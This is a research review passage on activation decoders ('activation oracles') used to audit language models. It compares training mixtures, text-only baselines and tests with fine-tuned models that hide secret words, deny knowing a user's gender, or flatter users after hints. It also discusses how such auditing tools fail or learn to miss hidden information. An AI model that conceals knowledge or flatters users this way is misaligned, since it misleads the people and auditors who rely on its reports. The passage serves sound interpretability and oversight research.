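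The comparison on Qwen3-8B tests the effect of context prediction with the number of examples held equal. The mixture with classification and the reduced full mixture both had 400,000 examples, but 60 percent of the second was context prediction. This left about 160,000 items with written questions and answers, and about 200,000 of the items dropped to make room for it were converted examples. The reduced mixture still did better on most of the tests, so at that point another 200,000 converted examples helped less than the same amount of context prediction. The full mixture of a million examples did better still, so quantity also mattered.

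The first converted examples may still be useful. The model might learn most of what it can from each of the seven datasets in the first few thousand items, and the reduced mixture would keep that benefit. *Building Better Activation Oracles* offers some support for this, since most of the improvement on its tests appeared within the first tenth of training. Its experiments don't isolate the effect of classification either. They change the layers, the strength of the injected vectors, the text for context prediction and the conversational questions (the most helpful single change), but not the converted datasets.

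Two further experiments would give a clearer answer. One would replace the converted examples in the full mixture with more context prediction. The other would compare system-prompt questions alone with an even split between those and converted examples, holding the total at 64,000. Each mixture would need its own learning rate, and the tests should include yes/no questions scored by AUC so that practice with the format doesn't determine the result.

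### Open questions written from the same labels

Converted examples can be open questions as well as yes/no questions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* used a language model to write open questions about AG News stories, SST-2 fragments and texts from 13 other sources. This produced about 950,000 question-and-answer pairs from 245,000 texts. AG News supplied about a fifth of the pairs and SST-2 about 7 percent. No text was longer than 64 tokens.

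For labelled texts, the instructions listed aspects to ask about. For SST-2, these included what the reviewer praised or criticised and the overall verdict. At least one question had to address the labelled property, and its answer had to use distinctive phrases from the text instead of the label. The instructions also banned stock questions such as "What is the overall tone?". Each text also had a one-sentence summary, which the training script paired with one of 51 ways of asking for the gist.

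In one example, the text is "could easily be called the best korean film of 2002". The question is what overall evaluation the text expresses about the film, and the answer is "It could easily be called the best Korean film of 2002." This answer prevents the decoder from learning a shortcut from the vector to the word "positive". However, the decoder now gets almost the same reward for reproducing the text as for answering well. The first stage of training also encourages reproduction, since it teaches an adapter (a small network that turns one vector into 64 inputs for the decoder) to reconstruct the original text. A decoder trained this way could become very good at text inversion.

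The project compared its decoder with retrained versions of the Activation Oracle and of Pan and colleagues' LatentQA system, and with two methods that need no training. All answered 1,500 questions from single vectors: 593 on classification, 700 on facts and 207 on the gist of a text. The scores below are BERTScores, which compare numerical representations of the words in two answers, so a paraphrase can score well. On the scale used here, unrelated answers can score below zero.

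| Target model | Method | Classification | Facts | Gist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.315 | 0.374 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | Activation Oracle | 0.319 | 0.158 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-4B | LatentQA | 0.308 | 0.349 | 0.309 |
| Qwen3-4B | Patchscopes (untrained) | −0.047 | −0.340 | −0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.356 | 0.421 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation Oracle | 0.344 | 0.397 | 0.312 |
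| Llama-3.1-8B | LatentQA | 0.348 | 0.408 | 0.317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patchscopes (untrained) | 0.016 | −0.322 | −0.009 |

The trained methods nearly tie on classification. Individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.16, which gives each classification average a margin of about 0.013, and the differences are too small to rank the methods. On facts, the Activation Oracle falls far behind on Qwen3-4B, but on Llama-3.1-8B it is within 0.024 of the best method. A general weakness at retrieving facts should have shown up on both models, so it seems at least as likely that the cause is something about the Qwen3-4B training run, such as its prompt format.

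An ablation suggests why classification separates the methods so poorly. When the project removed the activations but kept the decoder's trained adjustments, the decoder still did substantially better on classification questions than the untrained decoder. On facts and gist, it was still much weaker than the full system. Much of the classification score therefore reflects familiarity with the questions and the style of the answers. The ablation is close to a question-only baseline, and it shows that open questions can be as easy to answer without the activations as unbalanced yes/no questions.

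Another experiment tested transfer between kinds of question. A decoder trained on classification and gist scored 0.143 on facts, compared with 0.361 for one trained on all three. The adapter had already learned to reconstruct whole texts, so the facts were probably available to the first decoder, but it hadn't been trained to extract them. Adding the fact questions left the score on classification and gist at 0.314. Training on facts after the other questions instead lowered that score to 0.195, so it is better to mix the tasks than to teach them in sequence. Converted classification data seems to teach skills that carry over to similar questions but not far beyond them, at least for this design.

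All these scores depend on overlap with a reference answer, which is a crude measure of correctness. In one case the text reported that Syria had pulled security forces out of parts of Lebanon, and the decoder answered that Lebanese forces were moving into a refugee camp. The answer is wrong but shares enough words for partial credit. Two language models judged 50 answers of each kind against the source texts. For classification questions, they rated 40 to 54 percent of answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24 to 26 percent at least partly right about the details. Yes/no questions are much easier to mark, which is a good reason to keep some in any test.

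### Comparison with linear probes

A researcher who cares about only one label can train a linear probe on it, so a decoder trained for that label should do at least as well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* compared the two on a published set of difficult tasks about models' written reasoning. Decoders trained narrowly on a task quite consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

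The decoders did not outscore the probe, even though a decoder has billions of weights and a probe has a few thousand. Decoders might infer things the target model never worked out, but if they were doing much of that here, they should have outscored a probe that can only take a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Perhaps the activations contained little more about these labels than a probe could find, or perhaps the training did not teach the decoders to extract the rest. The tasks concern reasoning, so results might differ for sentiment or topic labels.

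For a fixed label, then, narrow training yields an expensive probe. The case for converted data has to rest on questions for which nobody has trained a probe. A probe is still useful for judging the decoder's answers to such questions, because it gives an estimate of how much information the vector holds. The researcher trains it on the held-out dataset's own labels, which the decoder never sees, and calculates the share of the probe's advantage over guessing that the decoder recovers:

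r = (AUC_decoder − 0.5) / (AUC_probe − 0.5)

Suppose probes reach an AUC of 0.98 on one dataset and 0.75 on another. A decoder that scored 0.90 on the first and 0.70 on the second would recover 83 percent and 80 percent of the probes' advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5). It would have used the information it received about equally well on both datasets, even though its second score is much lower.

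## Why a correct answer may come from the input text alone

A decoder that recovers most of a probe's advantage has used the vector well, but we can't tell from its score what information it extracted.

### Three routes to one answer

Given a question about the film fragment "contains no wit, only labored gags", a decoder can recover the gist of the text and judge it for itself, or it can read a judgement that the target model has already formed. If the questions are unbalanced, the decoder can also answer from the question alone. An auditor learns how the target model judges the review only if the decoder reads the target's judgement.

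The wording of the question can even override the information in the vector. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues gave a decoder activations from a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin and asked for the official currency. When the prompt added that the currency must be the shekel, the decoder answered that it was. It corrected a more tentative suggestion of the forint to "New Zealand dollar".

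The loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so training on text labels rewards all three routes equally except on text that the target misclassifies. If the target misclassified 4 percent of the film fragments, about 1,920 of the 48,000 SST-2 examples would penalise a decoder that accurately reported the target's classification. The other 46,080 wouldn't distinguish that decoder from one that classified the text. Even the 1,920 might not distinguish them at first, because a decoder that starts as a copy of the target will tend to misclassify the same fragments.

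The route a decoder learns probably depends on the label. Context prediction trains the decoder to recover text, and as a language model it can already judge a review, so the text route needs little further learning. But when a linear probe can easily predict the label, the vector contains a simple signal that may be easier to use than traces of words. A single decoder could well use different routes for different datasets.

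### What an activation can add to the text

For a fixed target model, the activation is a function of the input:

h = g(x)

Here g stands for running the model on the text x up to a given layer and token. Anyone with both the text and the model can compute h, so being handed h tells them nothing new. To put this in the terms of information theory, let X, H and Y be the text, the activation and the label of a randomly chosen example. Then P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X), and therefore

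I(Y; H | X) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures in bits how much H reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. There are two ways to split up the information that X and H jointly carry about Y:

I(Y; X) + I(Y; H | X) = I(Y; H) + I(Y; X | H)

The second term is zero and the last can't be negative, so I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X). The activation contains at most as much information about the label as the text does.

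This holds for any Y, including whether the target model represents the review as hostile, because for a fixed model that also depends only on the text. So an activation can reveal "more than the text" only in the sense that it reveals something a person with the text but without the model could not work out.

When we don't know which model processed the text, we can write the activation as h = g(x, m), where x is the text and m is the model's weights. Suppose half of the plausible models represent "Platypuses are not venomous" as true and the other half represent it as false. The text alone then leaves one bit of uncertainty about Y, whether the target model represents the statement as true. An activation that reveals the answer removes that uncertainty, so I(Y; H | X) = 1.

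The dataset's own label doesn't depend on the model, so a reader who knows the zoology can again work it out from the text without the activation.

Privileged information is any fact about the target model that can be learned from its internal state but not from the input text and general knowledge. Li and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also excludes anything that prompting the target would reveal. If a model has a false belief about platypuses and states it when asked, the belief is privileged only under the first definition. A secret that the model refuses to state is privileged under both.

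The inequality assumes a reader of unlimited ability. A real reader might fail to multiply two long numbers that the target has already multiplied, and the activation would then be more useful than the text. A fair comparison therefore needs a reader that has as much knowledge and reasoning ability as the decoder.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, cite a proof that, under mild conditions, no two inputs give a model the same full set of last-layer vectors. In principle, the vectors of all the tokens together therefore retain the whole text. To recover it in practice, they work through the positions in order. At each position, they adjust a trial input until GPT-2 reproduces the known vector, then look for a nearby real token that does the same. Their slowest setting recovered 97.5 percent of 200 ten-token web texts exactly.

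The method recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its errors involved common function words. Content words usually matter most for a label like topic or sentiment, though "no" matters in our film fragment. The method needs the model's weights and a vector for every token, so its results don't show what a decoder could recover from one vector.

### Giving a model the text instead

A simple check is to give a model the original text and the question but no activations. Its score is called the text-only baseline. Li and colleagues measured this baseline on six tasks from earlier evaluations of decoders. The tasks come from the same collection of factual relations that Karvonen and colleagues converted for training. In each task, a snippet of text mentions something, such as the iPhone 4s, and the decoder must supply a related fact, such as the company that developed it.

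The decoder was a copy of the target model, trained on Pan and colleagues' system-prompt questions. It received the activations of every token at one layer, and its scores are averages over layers 1 to 15. The text-only model was another copy of the target model, without this training. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

| Task | Examples | Llama decoder | Llama, text only | Ministral decoder | Ministral, text only |
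|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
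| Average of the six tasks | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

If the activations had supplied useful knowledge that the text-only model lacked, the decoder should have scored higher than that model. On average, it matched the text-only model on Llama-3.1-8B and scored lower on Ministral-8B. Patchscopes, the untrained method, averaged only 0.38 and 0.27 respectively, even though it had one attempt per decoder layer and only one attempt had to be right.

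These averages give the 36 food examples the same weight as the 1,344 examples about athletes' positions. When tasks are weighted by their number of examples, the Llama decoder scores higher than its text-only counterpart (0.71 to 0.66), while the Ministral decoder still scores lower than its counterpart (0.66 to 0.69). Llama's advantage comes from the two athlete tasks, and the difference is statistically significant on both.

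That lead is some evidence for the decoder, but the scoring may also explain it. Li and colleagues point out that models without decoder training give longer answers, so they may use up their 20 tokens before reaching the right word. A text-only model trained on the same questions as the decoder would be a fairer comparison.

A tie means that the test can't rule out that the decoder recovered the text, because a model with no access to the target's internals does just as well. Li and colleagues conclude that tasks like these can reveal only whether information about the input was lost on its way into the activations.

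This applies to converted datasets too. Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare their held-out classification scores with those of a model given the text. For labels that describe the text, a capable text-only model's score is roughly an upper limit on the decoder's. The gap between the two scores shows how much information was lost between the text and the answer.

### Recovering the text and then answering

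The text-only model has an advantage over the decoder because it gets the exact words. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to support the same answers. They used 8.8 million web passages to train an inverter, a model that reproduces a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave the recovered text and the question to a model that received no activations.

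Given the vectors of all tokens, the inverter recovered the text almost perfectly, scoring above 95 out of 100 for both target models on BLEU, a measure of overlap between word sequences. Two copies of each target model then answered questions from the recovered text. One was an ordinary copy, and the other had been trained to answer Pan and colleagues' questions from text.

| Task | Llama decoder | Recovered text, ordinary Llama | Recovered text, trained Llama | Ministral decoder | Recovered text, ordinary Ministral | Recovered text, trained Ministral |
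|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Food | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Position | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Company | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Constellation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

An ordinary Llama working from recovered text does at least as well as the decoder on four tasks, but worse on athletes' positions and sports. Poor recovery can't explain those two results, because Llama scored almost the same when given the original text (0.59 and 0.76). Either the decoder got something from the activations that a reader of the text doesn't have, or Llama lost some points because its answers were longer.

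On sport, the gap reverses with Ministral, so a real advantage for the decoder is less likely. Both decoders stay ahead only on position, by 0.08 and 0.04. Nothing in the experiment explains why activations would help with positions in particular.

The trained copies' scores are harder to interpret. On sport, one scored 0.39 with Llama and the other 0.77 with Ministral, though the inverter recovered the text almost perfectly for both. The low score probably comes from something in that training run rather than from information missing from the text. Training a text-only model on the decoder's questions therefore doesn't necessarily make it a stronger baseline.

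Most converted examples supply a single vector, from which much less of the input text can be recovered. The best single-vector inverter for Llama had a BLEU score of 13. It reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". An ordinary Llama model answering from such reconstructions was right 5 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the task. It still beat Patchscopes on five of the six tasks when Patchscopes had one attempt and used a vector from the same layer.

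Supplying only a single vector should hinder text inversion when the question is about a specific fact. If the question is which team moved, for example, losing the name of the stadium matters a great deal. A single vector offers less protection for questions about topic and sentiment, such as "Is this article about Sports?", because a decoder can often answer those from a rough idea of the text.

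Both experiments show that a decoder could answer correctly from the input text alone, but they can't show that it does, since it might give the same answers by reading the target model's judgement.

### Writing out the text before seeing the question

A decoder that reads the vector and answers the question in a single step doesn't show which route it took. When the answer is wrong, an auditor can't tell whether the vector lacked the information or the decoder mishandled it. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, propose splitting the process into two steps. Their method, AVPO, first produces a text from the vector without seeing any question. A separate model then answers the question using only that text, which the auditor can also read.

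The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens from the vector of the last token. It then writes eight versions of each text, and each version x̂ receives a score:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G measures how well another model can answer a question about the gist from x̂ alone, and D measures the same for a question about a detail. A measures how well the names and numbers in x̂ match those in the original. Further training makes the inverter more likely to write versions like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write versions like the low-scoring ones.

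The test texts came from six kinds of source, including AG News and SST-2. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a retrained Activation Oracle scored 0.423 and a retrained LatentQA decoder scored 0.475. AVPO scored 0.458 before preference training and 0.608 after four rounds. AVPO reached 0.624 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the inverter.

The comparison probably favours AVPO. Its answers came from Qwen3-32B, while the Activation Oracle, an 8-billion-parameter model, produced its own. Qwen3-32B also supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers. The recovered texts became repetitive, and in 28 percent of them at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. Even so, the results strengthen the case that a single vector often holds enough of a short text to answer questions about it.

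Zhao and colleagues also tested one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, a kind of text that wasn't in the training data. Decoders that answered directly made up a name for 87 to 99 percent of the patients, while AVPO did so for 10 percent. AVPO usually left the name out, which is safer for an auditor than a made-up name. However, it got only 3 percent of the names right, compared with 9 percent for the best of the others.

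Readable text makes errors easier to find but doesn't help with privileged information. The inverter's rewards all depend on the original text, so training never encourages it to report how the target interpreted that text. If the target misread "contains no wit, only labored gags" as praise, a perfect inverter would still return the original fragment, and the second model would label it negative. AVPO is therefore better suited to questions about what a text contained than to questions about the model that read it.

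### Evidence from different layers

If a decoder reads the target's judgement, it should do better at depths where the target has already computed one. The classification scores fit this, since they held up at 33 and 66 percent depth but dropped substantially at 0 and 10 percent. But the decoder had not been trained on layers that early. Karvonen and colleagues think that this and a lack of relevant information in those layers both probably contribute to the drop.

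A decoder that recovers the input text and then classifies it would also do badly at early layers. The classification test supplied one vector from near the end of the text, and in the first layers such a vector reflects little besides its own token, because attention has had few chances to bring in earlier words. Zhao and colleagues also found that text is substantially harder to recover from early layers.

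Supplying the vectors of all tokens removes this obstacle, because even in the first layers every word is then present in one of the vectors. Figures from Li and colleagues allow a rough comparison across layers. They trained their Llama decoder only on layer 15 of 32. On five of the six tasks, its average score over layers 1 to 15 was within 0.02 of its score at layer 15. On the sixth, the food task, the average was higher, at 0.45 against 0.30.

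On average, the decoder did about as well on shallower layers as on the layer it was trained on. By those shallower layers, the target has had fewer layers in which to retrieve an athlete's sport, which suggests that the decoder retrieved some of the sports itself. This is only suggestive, because the decoder could have done badly on a few layers without changing the average much, and the target may retrieve some facts early on.

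A better experiment would train a decoder on every layer and test it both with one vector and with all of them, so that none of the test inputs would be unfamiliar to it. High accuracy from the full set of vectors at layer 1 would then have to come mostly from the decoder's own computation, because the target model would have processed the input very little by that layer.

### What a single vector can still show

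A correct answer from a single vector is still informative, because the full text determines the label but one particular vector may not contain it. If a decoder can detect the hostile tone from the layer 18 vector at "gags", then by that layer the target has gathered enough information about the fragment at that token to identify its tone. Repeating the question at other tokens and layers would show where this happens, which a text-only baseline can't do.

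It remains unclear how much the decoder contributed to the answers, and linear probes raise the same doubt on a smaller scale. A probe may detect a property that the target model represents, or it may just learn which words go with which label. One way to check is a control task, in which the labels are arbitrary. Li and colleagues credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang (2019) and compare it to shuffling the facts in their own test on invented people.

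Suppose a script randomly assigns 100 towns to group A or group B and pairs each news sentence with the question "Is this a group A text?" The target model has no information about these groups, so its activations can't encode which group a town belongs to. If a classifier answers correctly for new sentences about the same towns, it must have identified the town from the activation vector and learned the town's group during training. Even a linear probe could do this, since it has thousands of weights and only 100 assignments to learn.

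The same sentences can also carry a real label, such as whether the town is in Europe. The useful quantity is the difference

S = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels

If a probe scores 92 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the arbitrary ones, the first score is little evidence that the target represents continents. If it instead scores 60 percent on the arbitrary labels, the probe was much less able to learn labels by itself, so its success on the real ones more likely comes from the target's own processing.

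The same result would be weaker evidence if it came from a decoder, because a decoder already has information about which towns are in Europe before its training begins, while a probe starts with none. The decoder would learn the real labels more easily than the arbitrary ones even if it recovered only the town's name from the activations and supplied the location itself. Ruling that out requires questions that the target model can answer but the decoder can't answer on its own.

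## Tests in which the text does not give the answer

Researchers have two ways to write questions that the text does not answer. In one, the decoder always receives activations from the same words, and only the text before those words in the target model's input changes. In the other, fine-tuning puts a fact that the text never mentions into the target model's weights.

To compare the two, split the text into t, the tokens whose activations the decoder receives, and c, the context before them. The activation is then

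h = g(c, t, m)

where m stands for the target model's weights, as before. A same-tokens test holds t and m fixed and varies c. For example, "That's all I have to say about it" could end a glowing review or a hostile one, and a decoder that gets only this sentence's activations has to rely on what attention carried into them. A weights test holds the text fixed and varies m. Two models may both read "My name is Maria Silva" when only one of them has learned that she likes pizza.

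Only a weights test requires privileged information, because anyone with the full text of a same-tokens test can find the answer in c. But a same-tokens test still detects a decoder that relies only on the supplied words.

### Invented people

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* introduces PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews about people who don't exist. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a target model on these texts, gave it prompts containing a person's name and asked a decoder for that person's attributes. The decoder had trained on Pan and colleagues' system-prompt questions, but not on the PersonaQA texts or any converted data.

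PersonaQA has three versions. In the plausible version, the attributes suit the name. In the shuffled version, the same attributes go to different people, so an Egyptian name no longer suggests that the person is from Egypt. In the fantasy version, the attributes, like the people, are fictional. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes for Llama-3.1-8B. The text-only model receives the name but no activations.

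| Version | Text only | Patchscopes (untrained) | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained decoder lost nearly all its accuracy when the name was no longer a clue to the answer. Patchscopes kept some of its accuracy, but it had one attempt per decoder layer, and most of its correct answers were sports and board games, which have few likely answers to guess from.

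Li and colleagues also scored the decoder against the original, unshuffled facts, which the target model had never learned. The decoder did better on these than on the facts the target model had learned. This is consistent with the decoder recovering the name from the activations and then answering from its own associations.

The zeros on the fantasy version are weaker evidence, because the decoder would have had to produce words it had never encountered in training. Li and colleagues therefore also trained the decoder on the fantasy people, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten values per attribute. The decoder averaged 24 percent when the target model had also been trained on these people and 27 percent when it had not. Guessing among ten values would be right about 10 percent of the time, so guessing accounts for part of each score. In the second case, any accuracy beyond guessing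 must have come from what the decoder had learned.

### A more favourable result on the same test

The original dataset isn't public, so Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version with guidance from its creators. Claude Sonnet 4 generated profiles of 100 people, with attributes that suited their names. A script then shuffled each attribute separately among the people, so that nobody kept their own. For example, Ahmed Hassan's country, food and sport might change from Egypt, koshari and football to Italy, jollof rice and cricket. The target models trained on 500 texts about each person.

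The decoder received every activation from a short sentence, such as "My name is Ahmed Hassan", along with an open question about one attribute. On the open-weight models, accuracy was about 5 percent for an untrained copy and about 14 percent for a decoder trained on the full mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 percent. The trained decoders had trained only on the original models' activations, so the right answers were in neither the text nor the decoder's weights.

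Some of that rise could still come from better guessing. Shuffling moves the attributes between people but doesn't change how common each one is. If a share f(v) of the people have the value v, and the decoder answers v for a share g(v) of them, then answers unrelated to the person would be right with probability

A₀ = Σ_v f(v) g(v)

Suppose football is the favourite sport of 15 people in 100, and the decoder says "football" for 60 of the 100. Even if its guesses are unrelated to each person's favourite, it would be right about 9 percent of the time. An untrained copy that rambles would miss these chance matches, so its lower accuracy may come partly from how it answers. Subtracting each decoder's own A₀ from its accuracy would settle this.

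It is also unclear how high a perfect decoder could score. The fine-tuned models' own accuracy drops from over 80 percent on open questions to about 55 percent on yes/no ones. Fine-tuning may have taught them to produce the facts in one kind of reply without storing them in a form that other prompts bring up. If so, the activations for "My name is Ahmed Hassan" may contain little information about jollof rice. In a related dataset with enough examples of each attribute to train linear probes, Li and colleagues' probes reached only about 25 percent.

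The decoders look better on the yes/no version. On all four target models, decoders trained on the full mixture clearly beat both the untrained copies and the decoders trained only on system-prompt questions. On Llama and Qwen, the decoders also answered these questions better than the fine-tuned models themselves, which they could not have done by only repeating what the target would have said. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the decoders may access information that the target does not use well when it has to answer yes or no.

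### Secret words

The secret-word test uses 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that researchers fine-tuned to play Taboo, a guessing game in which one player gives clues to a word without saying it. Each copy has its own secret word, such as "moon" or "cloud", which doesn't appear in its fine-tuning data. Karvonen and colleagues gave each model the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and passed the activations from this prompt to the decoder. The prompt contains no clue to the word, so the decoder can't get the answer by recovering the prompt's text.

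The choice of tokens mattered about as much as the training data. Given activations from the whole prompt, the decoder trained only on system-prompt questions found 4.4 percent of the words, and the decoder trained on the full mixture, which had 936,000 more examples, found about 21 percent. But the first decoder reached 21.6 percent when given only the vector from the token that opens the assistant's turn. The second decoder also improved with this single vector.

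Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar game on Qwen3-8B. The large gains on that model from adding converted examples, and especially from adding context prediction, came from two tests, secret words and invented people. The larger training set may explain part of the gain from converted examples.

The other two secret-keeping tests are less suitable for this purpose. One hides an instruction in base64, a standard encoding that writes text as letters and digits. A capable reader could decode the prompt, so the text does contain the answer. The other uses models that learned the user's gender during fine-tuning and deny knowing it. The model trained on the full mixture was right 97 percent of the time, and 99.5 percent when it received only the last ten tokens. MD Gender, one of the converted datasets, gives direct practice at this question. However, training on system-prompt questions alone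 reached 91 percent at the best learning rate, so that practice can explain little of the accuracy.

### Subtracting the text

Another way to stop the text from helping is to run two models on the same prompt and give the decoder the difference between their activations:

v = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Subtracting one activation vector from another cancels out much of what they have in common, including information about the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues did this with models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice. The prompt was a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. GPT-5 then had to work out the subject of the fine-tuning from ten of the decoder's answers.

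The average score was 2 out of 5, which on this scale means getting the topic roughly right. This matched the score of an existing method for comparing models, which needed tuning for each task. But in some runs GPT-5 could also question the two models, so the score doesn't reflect the decoder's work alone.

### Same words, different state

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (2026), Jakkli and colleagues ran same-tokens tests on Qwen3-32B, using the decoder that Karvonen and colleagues had released for it. They wrote 25 pairs of problems in which one problem was complete and the other left out some information. For example, one problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's responses to both problems in a pair.

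The decoder gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59 percent of the time when the problem was complete. Its answers evidently depended on the fragment and hardly at all on the problem.

Failures on this test may not be entirely due to the decoder. *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which adapted the test, describes its version as using questions where the model lacks a key fact but doesn't detect the gap. If the target model hasn't detected the gap, its activations at "No, because it's a" may contain no information about it. A linear probe trained to tell the two versions apart at the same tokens would show whether that information is present.

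In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited the target model's reasoning so that it still wrote ". Wait," and backtracked, but for a different reason. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic method with a check of the last digit. The decoder's explanation changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the tokens the decoder received. In all the edited examples where the decoder updated correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. Attention may have copied the keyword forward, so a same-tokens test can't rule out text inversion.

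Their test for flattery compared responses in which a hint about the user's preference had changed the model's answer with responses given without a hint. The decoder's AUC was 0.60 when it received the whole response. The reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, that the decoder's default "No" had hidden its ability, concerns accuracy and so can't explain a low AUC. The small sample might. With ten scores of each kind, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about

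√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 10)) ≈ 0.13

so 0.60 is compatible both with guessing and with a moderately useful decoder.

In a single contrasting example, Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for talking like a pirate to the target model's activations, at a strength that barely altered the text. A language model reading the text detected no change, but the decoder reported one.

### The same-tokens test in AObench

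*Building Better Activation Oracles* includes a set of tests called AObench. One of them, "Not Just Reading Tokens", generalises the same-tokens design. It takes identical tokens from two different contexts, gives the decoder the activations from each in turn, and checks whether the two answers differ meaningfully. The researchers call this test particularly promising and report a significant improvement from their new training recipe.

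A decoder can pass this test without answering correctly if it invents a different story for each context. A stricter version would show a judge both contexts and both answers in random order and ask which answer belongs to which context. A decoder whose answers were unrelated to the contexts would score 50 percent.

Even a perfect score on the stricter version would not show whether the activations provide information that the full text doesn't. The same researchers trained a model on the decoder's task with the entire preceding text in place of the activations. It performed about as well as the decoder, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. Equal performance would be unsurprising, since a copy of the target model can compute the same activations from the same text.

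### Decoders that learn to miss a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* combines the two designs. Its target models are copies of Qwen3-8B that play the guessing game with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. The decoders, as described earlier, differ only in which model supplied their training activations. The table shows how often each kind of decoder named the hidden word exactly, averaged over the five words. It covers the copies that gave clues freely and were trained only on the game.

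| Activations come from | Decoder trained on unmodified model | Trained on a model hiding another word | Trained on a model hiding the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clue the model gives | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| A reply to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| A reply when told to think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| A fixed reply, such as "I understand." | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
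| A reply to an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first-row figures given earlier are for clues, where the text may give the word away. The fixed reply removes that help, because every copy processes the same request for a hint followed by the same neutral words. The decoder trained on the unmodified model still named the word 68 percent of the time. It had no other access to the word, so this is strong evidence that a decoder can report something that exists only in the target model's weights. But the result depends heavily on the target. When the copies had been trained to refuse requests for the word, the same decoder named it only about 2 percent of the time on the fixed reply.

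Training on a word-hiding model evidently harmed the decoder in two ways. On the fixed reply, even decoders trained on a different word lost almost all of their performance, which suggests a general loss. There was also a loss specific to the trained word, clearest in a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon". When this model gave clues, the decoder trained on "leaf" assigned a probability of 0.01 to "leaf" and 0.24 to "moon", while the decoder trained on "moon" assigned 0.07 to "leaf" and 0.14 to "moon". Both decoders received activations from the same model, so the difference must come from the decoders.

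The information had still reached the decoders. For clues, linear probes on the decoders' activations at a late layer picked the right word out of five about 93 percent of the time. A probe might do this by recognising the fine-tuned copy instead of the word, so an intervention gives firmer evidence. Switching off the decoder's adapter in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, so some of what the decoder had learned was suppressing the word. An auditor could not have spotted the errors from the decoder's confidence. On clues to "leaf", the decoder trained on that word gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.28 for "leaf".

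The study varied only the model that supplied the activations, so applying its result to converted data is an inference. If decoders do learn to ignore a signal that is present in every training example, a decoder trained on converted data could become worst at reporting the many things that stay constant in that data. For instance, the target model always reads a text and never writes one, and no true/false statement follows an instruction to lie.

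The comparison is imperfect because a hidden word that fine-tuning has forced into a model may leave a much stronger constant signal than an ordinary feature of a dataset. The full mixture also includes conversations and web pages, which vary many of the things that converted datasets hold fixed. A direct test would train one decoder on news stories alone and another on news stories and chat messages. Both would be trained on the same questions, none of them about where a text came from. If the inference is right, the decoder trained only on news stories should be worse at recognising a news story when later asked about a text's source.

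### Which results concern classification data

Few of these experiments change the amount of converted data and nothing else, so most of them say little about it in particular.

| Result | Role of converted data | What follows for converted data |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the original PersonaQA | None in training | Nothing directly |
| Invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Present in some mixtures | No measurable benefit |
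| Invented people and secret words, Qwen3-8B | Added to system-prompt questions | Probably helps, but the amount of data also grew |
| Yes/no questions about invented people | Added together with context prediction | May help, perhaps through practice with the format |
| Missing information and flattery | Part of the full mixture | Only the mixture as a whole was tested |
| Same-tokens test in AObench | Unchanged between recipes | The improvement came from other changes |
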